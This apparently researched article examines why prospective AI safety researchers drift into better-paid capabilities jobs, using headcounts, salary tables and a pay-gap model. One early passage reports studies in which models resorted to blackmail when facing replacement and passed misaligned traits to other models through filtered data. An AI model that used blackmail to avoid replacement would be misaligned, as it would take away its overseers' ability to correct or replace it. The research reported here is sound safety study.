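# Why people who could work on AI safety take better-paid technical jobs at AI companies instead

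## Who works on AI safety and who employs them

AI safety is the field of technical and policy work aimed at reducing the harm AI systems do or could do, from everyday misuse to the catastrophes that many in the field fear from much more capable systems. It draws heavily on people who could also get jobs building AI systems. Some of them take those jobs instead, partly for the higher pay.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a machine-learning researcher finishes a fellowship, a funded programme of a few months that prepares people for safety work, and has two job offers. One is to design tests for a nonprofit that checks AI models for dangerous behaviour. The other is from a frontier company, one of the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. There she would join the training team and help make the next model better than the last. She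 is qualified for both jobs for much the same reasons.

Safety work means technical or policy work whose main aim is to reduce harm from AI systems, whoever pays for it. In interpretability, for example, researchers study which patterns inside a trained model produce which behaviour, hoping to catch problems that the model's answers alone would hide. In red-teaming, they deliberately attack a model with misleading requests or staged situations to find its failures before someone else does. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, classifies 34.9% of them as interpretability, 19.3% as red-teaming and 18.2% as alignment training, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Almost all the papers come from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so these shares are a poor guide to policy work or to research that nonprofits publish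 on their own websites.

Two projects by research fellows at Anthropic illustrate the daily work. In one, models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals. In the other, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers that never referred to owls, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the preference. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even when the data was carefully filtered. The effect occurred only when both models had the same base model. A developer who trains a new model on an old model's output could therefore pass on a fault that no one can see in the data.

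Capabilities work is research and engineering aimed mainly at making AI systems more powerful or useful. A pre-training team, for example, runs the long first stage of training, in which a new model learns from an enormous body of text. Its members choose the data, keep the run going across thousands of chips, and look for ways to train a better model with the same computing power. Other engineers build coding agents, which write and run software for customers, and train the underlying models to complete more programming tasks.

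AI safety work and other technical work at AI companies share most of their tools. Someone who can find out why a model behaves badly in a staged test can usually find out why it fails at programming, and both tasks involve writing training code and running experiments. Alignment training overlaps most with commercial work, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is in many respects safer and is also easier to sell.

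### The employers and where their money comes from

Frontier companies employ both safety researchers and other technical staff, and pay them all with money from customers and investors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.29 billion, most of it from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. The company still made an operating loss of $693 million, and in November 2026 it raised money through a stock-market listing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and funds Google DeepMind. Safety researchers' salaries at these companies therefore come from AI sales or from investors who expect future sales.

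People in the field disagree about whether safety researchers should work at AI companies. Insiders can study a model before its release and may persuade the team that trains it to change something. But the company decides how much safety work to do and how to act on the results. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but within a year it had dissolved the team and both its leaders had left, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column reprinted in Mint. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a staff member at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, lists Anthropic's safety teams alongside nonprofits and a government institute as places where people do safety work. A commenter on the essay hopes that recent recruitment will not produce many new employees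 for the AI companies and calls that "a plus not a minus".

Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which study how to control and test AI systems, depend mainly on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major source. Its capacity-building team, which funds courses, fellowships, student groups and similar programs, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That team has 11 people, a third of the funder's staff for AI grants. The number of safety jobs outside companies and governments therefore depends considerably on how many proposals a few dozen people have time to read.

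Governments began hiring people to work on AI safety in 2023, when the United Kingdom founded what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier models and does its own research, with funding from the government's science and technology department. The United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Universities employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students who work on AI safety. Their pay comes from the universities and from research grants by public agencies and foundations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is one of the older university groups. Many academics who work on safety do not belong to a safety centre, so they are hard to count.

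Some researchers have no employer and live on grants while they pursue a project, often between a degree and a job. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, a testing organisation that began as a nonprofit, took such a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and did safety research alongside his doctorate. He had worried about whether this was financially responsible and what it would do to a stable career, but he recalls in the Coefficient Giving essay that with the grant "there was no excuse anymore".

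### The size of the field

The most detailed public count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, gives 604 full-time equivalents in technical safety work, across 67 active organisations, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, across 49. Two people who each work half time count as one full-time equivalent.

The author listed every organisation he could identify and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He calls each estimate "an intuitive guess". For frontier companies, he used research agendas and papers to count the teams that seemed to work on safety full time, and he concedes that he may have missed people there, especially those who spend only some of their time on safety. He estimated 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader put the safety team there at more than 40. Another reader noticed that each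 revision of the data had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the technical field might now have 50 to 100% more people than the estimate of 600, or 900 to 1,200. The author had other explanations for the revisions, including a longer list of organisations, so the inference is only a reason to treat 600 as a low estimate.

The growth figures are less reliable than the totals. A similar estimate for 2022 gave 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, but some of the rise since then appears only because the newer list of organisations is longer. The analysis also estimates that technical staff grew 21% a year, but the author assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of staff, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. A commenter compared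 the 21% with his own guess of 30 to 40% a year for capabilities work, based on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees to 3,000 and the rising number of machine-learning papers. Safety work may well be growing more slowly, but this comparison cannot establish that because the 21% is biased downwards.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted, reports a newer, narrower count. Olson asked the companies for staff numbers and got none, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and identified 373, among more than 11,000 employees, or roughly one in thirty. The count was generous in some respects, since it included fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who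 report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but again offered no figures. Anthropic objected partly to the definition, saying that its safety staff sit across all its main teams and that the count of 119 attributed to it "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risk.

The 373 can't be added to the 600 because the 2025 analysis already includes company safety teams, on a narrower definition. Glass.ai left out everyone at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. The definitions affect the counts a good deal. The 2025 analysis has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and only 15 at OpenAI, while Glass.ai found 119 safety staff of all kinds at Anthropic. One reader of the analysis was surprised that its company figures were so small.

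For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, estimates that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. This rough estimate draws on company disclosures and clues such as the 559 names on Meta's Llama 3 paper. On these numbers, the companies have about eight researchers for each full-time technical safety worker anywhere, though some people are counted in both groups. Such figures also go out of date quickly. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had roughly 5,300 employees of all kinds, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), so the March figure of 119 dates from when the company was smaller.

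### From a first course to a first job

Most people first learn about AI safety from a book, a blog, a student group or an introductory course, such as those that the nonprofit BlueDot Impact runs online. They then get practice through programmes such as ARENA, an intensive engineering course, and SPAR, which pairs beginners with a mentor for a remote research project. Full-time fellowships come next and are the main route to a job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts the programmes into a grid by track and by how ready an applicant should be. It places MATS, Astra, the Anthropic Fellows programme and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship in the most competitive technical tier, and the last two belong to frontier companies. Its author filled in the grid with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and acknowledges that any placement is debatable.

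MATS, a nonprofit, runs the best-known AI safety fellowship. Its call for applications, *MATS Autumn 2026 fellowship apply by June 7th*, describes ten weeks of research from 28 September to 4 December, with a stipend, money for computing, housing, meals and travel. Fellows work under mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. They therefore leave with a piece of research and a mentor who may know of a job opening, quite possibly at a frontier company.

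In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four strongest influences on their careers. Of 329 respondents, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the surveying team was funding. The team acknowledges that it found respondents partly through those organisations, and that people may have tailored their answers because a funder was asking. The survey covered people who were in the field or on their way into it, so it cannot show how the same programmes affected those who went elsewhere.

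Individual careers are less orderly than the sequence suggests. Gabriel Wu joined an informal discussion group at Harvard, did a research bootcamp and an internship at Redwood Research, led the student group, worked with the Alignment Research Center and then joined OpenAI's alignment staff. Neel Nanda had been "pretty sure" he would go into finance and came close to accepting a full-time post at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he spent a year on three safety internships and took a job at Anthropic. He now works at Google DeepMind. Hobbhahn went from his grant to MATS, where he developed the research plan for Apollo and met his first Apollo colleagues.

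### Salary, shares and vesting

The two offers in the opening example differ in form as well as amount. Both include a base salary, which is a fixed sum of cash, but the frontier company also promises shares in itself. The shares vest, meaning they become the employee's own over time according to a schedule. If a grant vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after one year keeps a quarter of it and forfeits the rest. Nonprofits, government institutes and universities have no shares to offer.

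Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes the company's terms for restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. Most of these awards vest fully only if the employee stays, normally for four years, and the registration of the share sale takes effect. Even long-serving employees therefore could not complete the vesting of these awards before the company went public.

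After a listing, staff and early investors usually agree not to sell their shares for a set period, called a lock-up. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that Anthropic chose to release its insiders' shares in stages, with some dates tied to its financial results. Trading began on 19 November 2026. Employees could sell 10% of their shares that day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Most must also commit to a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. A researcher who joins now starts her own four-year vesting period, and the number of shares she would lose by leaving falls each year unless the company grants her more.

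## What counts as drift

Drift is the movement of people who could do safety work into capabilities work or other commercial technical jobs. The researcher with two offers drifts if she joins the frontier company's training team. So does someone who leaves a nonprofit after three years to build coding agents.

Her choice would be a diversion, which is drift before a first safety job. A person trains for safety work or considers it, then starts elsewhere. Leaving the nonprofit is an exit, which is drift after a safety job. A reassignment is a move between safety and capabilities work at the same employer, and it counts as drift only when the move is towards capabilities work. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls two teams at DeepMind around 2018, both founded by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. One worked on safety. The other, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team",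 tried to develop general intelligence by training virtual characters in simulated worlds. A researcher who moved from the safety team to the danger team would have kept her employer and quite possibly her salary.

Exits are the easiest of these moves to find because a public career profile usually lists both jobs. Finding a diversion requires knowing what the person trained for or applied to before her first job. Reassignments may leave no public trace, since a "research scientist" can change teams and keep the title. The work can also change while the team stays the same. In 2019 Ngo and two colleagues on DeepMind's safety team trained virtual characters to follow written instructions, and a larger group at DeepMind later took up similar work.

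### Three tests

Under the task test, only the person's present work matters. If the main aim of that work is to reduce harm from AI, she has not drifted, whoever employs her. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a similar criterion, that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This criterion does not depend on who employs the researchers or what effect the research eventually has.

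Harding and Kirk-Giannini's criterion covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophe, and they complain that many people in the field treat the first three as marginal. Suppose a researcher leaves a nonprofit that tests models for deception and goes to a frontier company to reduce its chatbot's racial bias. By their criterion she still does safety work, but someone who cares only about catastrophic risk would say she has drifted. Anyone who applies the task test has to decide first which topics belong to safety, and that decision changes how many people count as having drifted.

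Aims are harder to observe than job titles. A researcher may want to prevent a disaster while her manager wants a product that doesn't embarrass the company, and one project can serve both aims. Outsiders therefore usually judge the work by the team's name.

The counterfactual test compares the job she took with what she would have done without it. Safety work has lost a researcher if she would otherwise have joined a nonprofit that tests models, but not if she would otherwise have gone to a bank. Her other offers and applications are good evidence of what she would have done, but the answer is still a guess. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI after DeepMind, thinks people at AI companies guess in their own favour. He argues that events could have gone in so many ways that a person can nearly always find a version in which her choice helped. Whether another candidate would have done the company job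 equally well affects how much harm drift does, but not whether she drifted.

The motive test separates moves caused by higher pay from moves that only happened to come with it. If someone who left a nonprofit for a company would have gone even for the nonprofit's salary and no shares, pay did not cause the move.

Real motives are seldom as clear as in that thought experiment. A commenter on Ngo's essay argues that people rarely decide to trade safety for money. Instead, their beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid option looks acceptable or even helpful. A researcher who has gone through this will sincerely report that she moved for the work. The shift is not inevitable, since another commenter writes that he could probably earn ten times his income in a capabilities job but refuses because he expects such work to hasten everyone's death. Ngo himself says that the money, prestige and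 proximity to power that come with important-seeming work were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, though other people, and perhaps Ngo himself, could not say how much of that was pay.

### Where the tests disagree

Suppose a university researcher joins a company's pre-training team for the same pay because she wants more computing power and better colleagues. She now does capabilities work and would otherwise have stayed in safety, so she has drifted under both the task test and the counterfactual test, but a higher university salary would not have kept her. Suppose another researcher leaves a nonprofit's interpretability team for a company's because it triples her pay, and she studies the same questions there. A study of how strongly money attracts people should count this second researcher, but a study of how many people have stopped doing safety work should not.

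Many engineers at frontier companies never considered safety work. They have much the same skills as safety researchers, so if skill alone were enough, nearly all of them would count as having drifted, and the word would mean little more than "works on capabilities". The counterfactual test excludes them because they were never going to do safety work. Drift therefore requires some earlier step towards safety work, and how large a step is a matter of judgement. Reading a book on AI risk seems too little. Finishing a fellowship or applying for a safety job is a more sensible threshold, partly because both leave records.

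Other people take a capabilities job to learn, and plan to come back. 80,000 Hours gave this plan qualified support in a 2023 career review. It described work at a leading AI company as one of the best ways to gain skills and contacts in AI, and guessed that for people early in their careers these matter more than the job's direct effect. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives examples of what such a person might learn. New model designs can force interpretability researchers to change their methods, and a feature such as document uploads can give attackers a new way in. Someone who has worked on the newest models is more likely to know about both.

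She drifts on her first day by the task test. The counterfactual test can't settle her case until she has either returned or stayed, and her own forecast is weak evidence. 80,000 Hours warned that employees can change their minds at such a company without meeting an argument they would have accepted beforehand. It advised people to keep six to twelve months of savings and to avoid any financial situation that would make switching hard. Holding unvested shares is one such situation. It makes sense to record her case as drift when she starts and as a return if she comes back.

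Training on human feedback is the standard example of work that fits both categories. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Engineers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the original model until it produces answers that the second model scores highly. The method works because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than write one.

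Like alignment training in general, this method makes a model both safer and easier to sell. OpenAI reported that its human judges preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told Ngo that this comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because OpenAI had trained the model to please those judges. But the method's commercial value is not in much doubt. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that a real chatbot needed it.

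So people who apply the task test to an engineer on a human-feedback team reach opposite verdicts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list training on human feedback among research that prevents or mitigates harm. According to Ngo, a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more powerful would have done very little of OpenAI's early work on it differently. Other alignment methods also serve both safety and capabilities. *Alignment and capabilities*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions debate, in which AI systems argue so that a judge can decide whose answer to trust. OpenAI researchers proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, and in their experiments it also made image classification more accurate.

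How the engineer's team handles conflicts between the two goals comes close to showing the main aim of the work, which the team's name can't settle. For instance, it helps to know whether the team will accept a less useful model or a later release to remove a dangerous behaviour. Outsiders seldom get to see these decisions, though.

The counterfactual test raises a dispute about history. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said he was "50-50" on whether human-feedback training had advanced capabilities unnecessarily. He said the idea was already around and someone else would soon have developed it. Ngo answers this kind of reasoning when he discusses the launch of ChatGPT. He argues that the most likely "someone else" was another group of researchers who also said they cared about alignment and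 also excused themselves by pointing to rivals. This history matters less for an engineer who joins a human-feedback team now, because every frontier company already uses the technique. Safety work has lost whatever she would have done at a nonprofit if that was her alternative, but her choice may have brought her closer to safety work if she would otherwise have gone into pre-training.

### A hundred alumni, counted in different ways

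In an invented example, a fellowship traces 100 of its former fellows. Sixty work at nonprofits, universities or government institutes, 20 on safety teams at frontier companies, and 10 in capabilities jobs at the same companies. The other 10 have left AI altogether, for example to teach or practise medicine.

The drift rate for the same group of alumni depends on whether joining a company safety team counts as safety work or as drift. If it counts as safety work, 80 alumni are in safety and 10 have drifted, so the drift rate is 10% and there are 8 safety workers for every drifter. If it counts as drift, 60 are in safety and 30 have drifted, so the drift rate is 30% and there are 2 safety workers for every drifter.

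The 10 who left AI are included in the 100 behind each percentage, but the ratios leave them out. If they had joined trading firms as programmers, they would be in commercial technical jobs and so count as drift. The more generous reading would then give a drift rate of 20% and a ratio of 4 to 1.

The other two tests lower the drift rate. Suppose that four of the 10 alumni in capabilities jobs never received a safety offer and would otherwise have joined an ordinary software company. Three turned down a safety job and would have done so even at equal pay, but would have taken it if the company had not made an offer. The last three turned down a safety job for the money. Six of the 10 count as drift under the counterfactual test, and only three under the motive test. Depending on the definition, the drift rate for the same group is now 3%, 6%, 10% or 30%. Published figures for real alumni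 are open to the same disagreement, so a rate or ratio is hard to interpret until its author has said how they counted company safety staff and people who left the field.

These counts are snapshots, and people keep changing jobs. Suppose that over the following year, eight of the 80 alumni in safety work, on the generous reading, take capabilities jobs, while five engineers who had done capabilities work join safety teams. The gross flow out of safety is eight, and the net flow, the number leaving minus the number joining, is three.

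Gross flow is the better guide to how strongly capabilities jobs attract trained people and how many posts safety employers have to refill. A small nonprofit that loses its two most experienced researchers has a serious problem even if two engineers join another safety organisation the same week. Net flow measures whether safety work gains or loses people overall. A net flow of zero could mean that nobody moved or that 50 people went each way, and it would hide a loss of experience if the people leaving were senior and those arriving were beginners. Net flow is the place to start for judging the total amount of safety work, with some allowance for experience.

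Alumni surveys measure the gross flow out of safety work better than the net flow. An engineer who moves from a company's capabilities team to a safety nonprofit without attending the fellowship does not appear in its records. A fellowship could at least ask what its fellows did before they arrived. If 15 of the 100 had come from capabilities jobs and 10 now hold them, the programme's alumni have moved towards safety work overall, even if the 10 alone suggest drift away from it.

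Whether company safety jobs count as drift also affects how many people are counted as entering or leaving the field. Geoffrey Irving, an early researcher on human feedback at OpenAI, later went to DeepMind and then to the UK's AI Security Institute. His last move was a return to the field if company safety work counts as drift, and a move within it otherwise.

### Safety teams inside frontier companies

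A researcher might leave a nonprofit for a frontier company's alignment team, much as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic. Higher pay may or may not be the reason. She would have kept doing safety work without the company's offer, so the field gains or loses only the difference between what she can achieve in the two places. By the task test, she has not drifted if the alignment team's main aim is to reduce harm, but people dispute whether it is.

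The argument for accepting it is that a researcher who stages situations to catch a model deceiving its users can do so at a nonprofit or at a company, with much the same methods. The company may even be the better place for research that needs the newest models. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a great deal of interpretability research doesn't need them, because second-tier models are now about as capable as the best ones used to be. But he thinks that some other research does, including work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

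Kidd also said that "all safety work is capabilities work", which helps the defenders of company jobs. A method that makes a model more trustworthy makes people more willing to use it, and companies can use such a method even when a nonprofit publishes it. If commercial usefulness turned safety research into capabilities work, much of the research at nonprofits and universities would count as capabilities work too. Critics who want to single out company jobs need a further reason.

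Defenders can also point to what insiders can change. Kidd argues that companies are more likely to adopt safety measures when researchers make them cheap. 80,000 Hours noted in 2023 that companies often lacked the staff to develop good internal policies on testing their models, and suggested that conscientious employees could act as part of a company's conscience. Its staff later restated this position in a reply disagreeing with *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about safety jobs at these companies. They added that for some readers even a non-safety role at such a company could be the best career step. That last claim doesn't affect how to classify anyone, because a capabilities job that turned out to be beneficial would still be a capabilities job.

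The argument for counting these jobs as drift rests largely on what company safety teams have produced. Ngo gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. In 2021 John Schulman, one of its leaders, told colleagues that it could count as alignment work because a model that can look things up should be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined, and the project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. None of them had to leave a safety job for a capabilities job. Ngo tells a similar story about Anthropic's first paper, which presented training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as alignment research. Capable assistants of that kind hardly existed yet, so the researchers had to develop the product before they could align it.

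One explanation for this pattern is that the company controls its safety teams' budgets and has good reason to favour projects that also improve its models. After a few years of such choices, an alignment team may do mostly commercial work even though none of its members has changed her mind. The members' shares also gain value when the models sell. This is the further reason that critics need, since it applies to company staff and much less to people who live on grants.

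Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* makes the arrangement look strange by imagining that Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one friendly "fossil fuel community" whose members go to the same parties. It points out that two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Greenpeace can campaign against oil without owning a well, whereas some safety researchers have to study a powerful model that somebody has built.

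Ngo's history is limited evidence because he writes as a participant, about a few influential projects, and does not estimate how much company safety research never helped a product. He praises some of that research, especially the early interpretability work at Anthropic, and he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He also thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, which would make it hard to classify not just company jobs but also the 60 alumni at nonprofits, universities and government institutes.

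Irving moved from safety work at AI companies to government. In his explanation of the move, which Ngo quotes, he writes that safety work inside companies improves safety but also speeds up AI progress as a whole. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

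## How the pay gap pulls researchers toward AI companies

Someone who shares Irving's unease about company work still has to decide how much income she would give up to avoid it. Her decision depends partly on the pay gap, which is the difference in total yearly pay, including shares, between a company job and the safety job she could get instead. Base salaries are fairly easy to compare because employers list ranges in their job postings. Shares are harder to value, and for many people they make up most of the gap.

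### What the jobs pay

A job posting gives the pay range an employer is prepared to offer, which can differ from what its staff earn. Employers also change their ranges within months, so comparisons are fairest between postings from about the same date.

OpenAI advertises both safety and capabilities jobs. Among the safety jobs, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* involves training agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, to avoid harmful actions. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) is a job in the same department. *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* involves studying whether people can detect misbehaviour in a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Among the capabilities jobs, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)* involves improving the models behind ChatGPT,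 *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* involves building AI systems that do AI research, and *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026) involves preparing the data for pre-training.

In January 2026, Anthropic had postings online for two safety jobs, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, and one capabilities job, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. Another Anthropic posting, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, from June, is for a job keeping the company's largest training runs going.

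The nonprofit figures come from METR's *Member of Technical Staff* and from a research scientist posting by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The university figure is a rough estimate of postdoctoral pay from *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), a newsletter article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Employer and job | Kind of work | Yearly salary | Date |
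|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, improving ChatGPT's models | Capabilities | $380,000–$500,000 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, automating AI research | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, data for pre-training | Capabilities | $445,000–$555,000 | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, scaling pre-training | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic, pre-training | Capabilities | $340,000–$425,000 | January 2026 |
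| OpenAI, agent safety | Safety, company | $380,000–$500,000 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI, monitoring models' reasoning | Safety, company | $250,000–$445,000 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | Safety, company | $295,000–$445,000 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic, interpretability | Safety, company | $315,000–$560,000 | January 2026 |
| Anthropic, alignment science | Safety, company | $315,000–$340,000 | January 2026 |
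| METR, technical staff | Safety, nonprofit | $286,000–$503,000 | June 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety, research scientist | Safety, nonprofit | $170,000–$220,000 | June 2026 |
| Epoch AI, estimate for postdocs | University | about $50,000 | May 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic staff receive shares on top of these salaries. The table has no figures for government institutes.

OpenAI often offers the same salary range for safety and capabilities jobs. The agent safety job pays the same as the job improving ChatGPT's models, and misalignment research pays the same as automating AI research. But the highest salaries are for capabilities jobs. OpenAI's job preparing training data starts at $445,000, the top of two of the three safety ranges, and another training job listed in June paid up to $555,000.

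Anthropic's January postings are more mixed. Pre-training pays $340,000 to $425,000, while alignment science pays at most $340,000 and interpretability up to $560,000. The June job pays up to $850,000, but comparing it with January safety salaries would be unfair because Anthropic may have raised pay across the company in between. The job also involves emergency calls, and sometimes evening and weekend work when a new model launches, so part of the salary may be compensation for the hours.

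A researcher who moves from safety to capabilities work at the same company therefore gains little or no base salary in most of these comparisons. None of the postings gives the size of the share grant, so companies could still give capabilities staff more in shares. But the salaries suggest that pay attracts people to the employer much more than to the type of work. This can help safety work, since an engineer who has trained commercial models could move to safety without a pay cut, and OpenAI tells applicants for the agent safety job that they need no earlier safety experience. But if Glass.ai's count of roughly one safety worker in 30 employees is anywhere near right, someone who joins a frontier company for the pay will find far more openings outside safety.

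Shares make the gap between employers much larger. Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at frontier companies earn around a million dollars a year in total, and that a few superstars earn more than $30 million. The million-dollar figure is a rough estimate for OpenAI researchers at two middle grades, from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. If it is about right, shares and bonuses make up at least half of such a researcher's pay. She would give up about $500,000 a year by moving to METR, even at the top of METR's range, and nearly $800,000 by moving to the Center for AI Safety.

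The pay gap is smaller for people at the start of their careers. The closest match for someone leaving a fellowship is OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer — Early Career Cohort* (2026), which pays $295,000. METR's range starts at $286,000, so a researcher with offers from both might lose only $9,000 a year in salary by choosing METR. She would lose $125,000 a year by starting at the bottom of the Center for AI Safety's range. In either case, she would also give up OpenAI shares, whose eventual value is unknown.

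### Why the companies can pay so much

Companies pay top researchers so much more than others partly because of what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. A small difference in ability can produce a very large difference in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace her.

Epoch AI argues that frontier companies have two reasons to pay a great deal for the best researchers. First, a handful of models serve ChatGPT's almost one billion users, so one improvement to a model can reach all of them. Second, computing power is scarce, so a company can run only so many large experiments. Suppose it can run ten, and a very good researcher would learn something useful from two of them while the best would learn from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they would find the same two results. If the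 company expects to earn billions from the third result, it can afford to pay a great deal for the person who finds it.

Competition also raises pay, since a company that believes it is in a race may pay heavily for even a small advantage. Meta allegedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. Epoch AI also mentions that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and that many of these researchers manage teams. It can't say how much of the pay comes from the superstar effect because it has no good way to measure researchers' quality.

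A safety nonprofit gains much less than an AI company does from hiring a slightly better researcher. If that researcher designs a somewhat better test for deception, the public may be safer, but no customer pays the nonprofit for it. AI companies' budgets grow as more people use AI, while the nonprofit's doesn't. Epoch AI expects the superstar effect to strengthen for that reason, which would widen the pay gap most for the people nonprofits would find hardest to replace.

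### A model of the choice

A simple model relates the pay gap to the number of people who leave safety work. Let S be the yearly pay of the safety job, C the yearly pay of the company job, and w the person's pay sacrifice, meaning the most she would give up each year to do safety work. She takes the safety job if w is at least as large as the pay gap, C − S.

Suppose 100 people each have two offers, one for a safety job and one for a better-paid technical job at an AI company. To take the safety job, 40 of them would give up at most $100,000 a year, 30 at most $300,000, 20 at most $600,000, and 10 any sum. If the company pays $150,000 more, it gets the first 40 people. If it pays $400,000 more, it gets 70, and at $700,000 more it gets 90.

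The effect of a pay rise depends on how many people have limits near the current gap. If the company pays $700,000 and the nonprofit $300,000, the gap is $400,000 and 30 people choose the nonprofit. Raising the nonprofit's pay by $50,000 attracts nobody else, because the $350,000 gap is still more than the next group would accept. Raising it by $100,000 narrows the gap to $300,000 and attracts all 30 people in that group. Real people's limits don't fall into four groups, so a real nonprofit would gain people more gradually.

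Hiring those 30 extra people is expensive. The nonprofit used to pay 30 researchers $300,000 each, or $9 million a year. It now pays 60 researchers $400,000 each, or $24 million. The $15 million increase comes to $500,000 per additional researcher, $100,000 more than each of them earns, because the nonprofit also pays an extra $100,000 to each of the 30 people who would have come anyway. It could avoid this by paying more only to people with company offers, but colleagues who had accepted less for the sake of the work might resent it.

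In the model, the pay sacrifice is what a researcher gives up by choosing safety work over capabilities work. But at a frontier company with a safety team, she can do safety work for about the same pay as capabilities work. Choosing a nonprofit over that team means giving up the whole pay gap, which she will do only if she objects to the company itself or thinks she can do better work elsewhere. A nonprofit may therefore lose many people who would have refused the same money for capabilities work but will take it for safety work at a company. Whether the safety field has lost them too depends on whether company safety jobs count as part of it.

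Some people would choose the company even for equal pay because it has more computing power or better colleagues, so their pay sacrifice is negative. The model also assumes everyone has both offers, although many people have only one. A person's limit can fall over time if her beliefs shift in the way the commenter on Ngo's essay described.

Economists call the wage difference that results from such preferences a compensating differential. The best-known study of it among scientists, Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), compared the job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received. Employers that let researchers publish their findings tended to offer less money. Comparing offers made to different people hides this trade-off, because more capable scientists get offers that are better in both respects. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach's *Not All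 Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014) examined how much doctoral scientists value the freedom to publish when they consider jobs in industry. As the title suggests, scientists differ in whether they will accept lower pay for that freedom. If safety researchers differ in a similar way, no single salary would keep all of them in safety work.

### University researchers as a test

Nobody has published matched job offers for safety researchers. The closest evidence comes from AI researchers who move from universities to companies. The pay gap between the two widened over two decades, and economists can track people's moves through official records. The model predicts that more researchers will leave universities as the gap grows.

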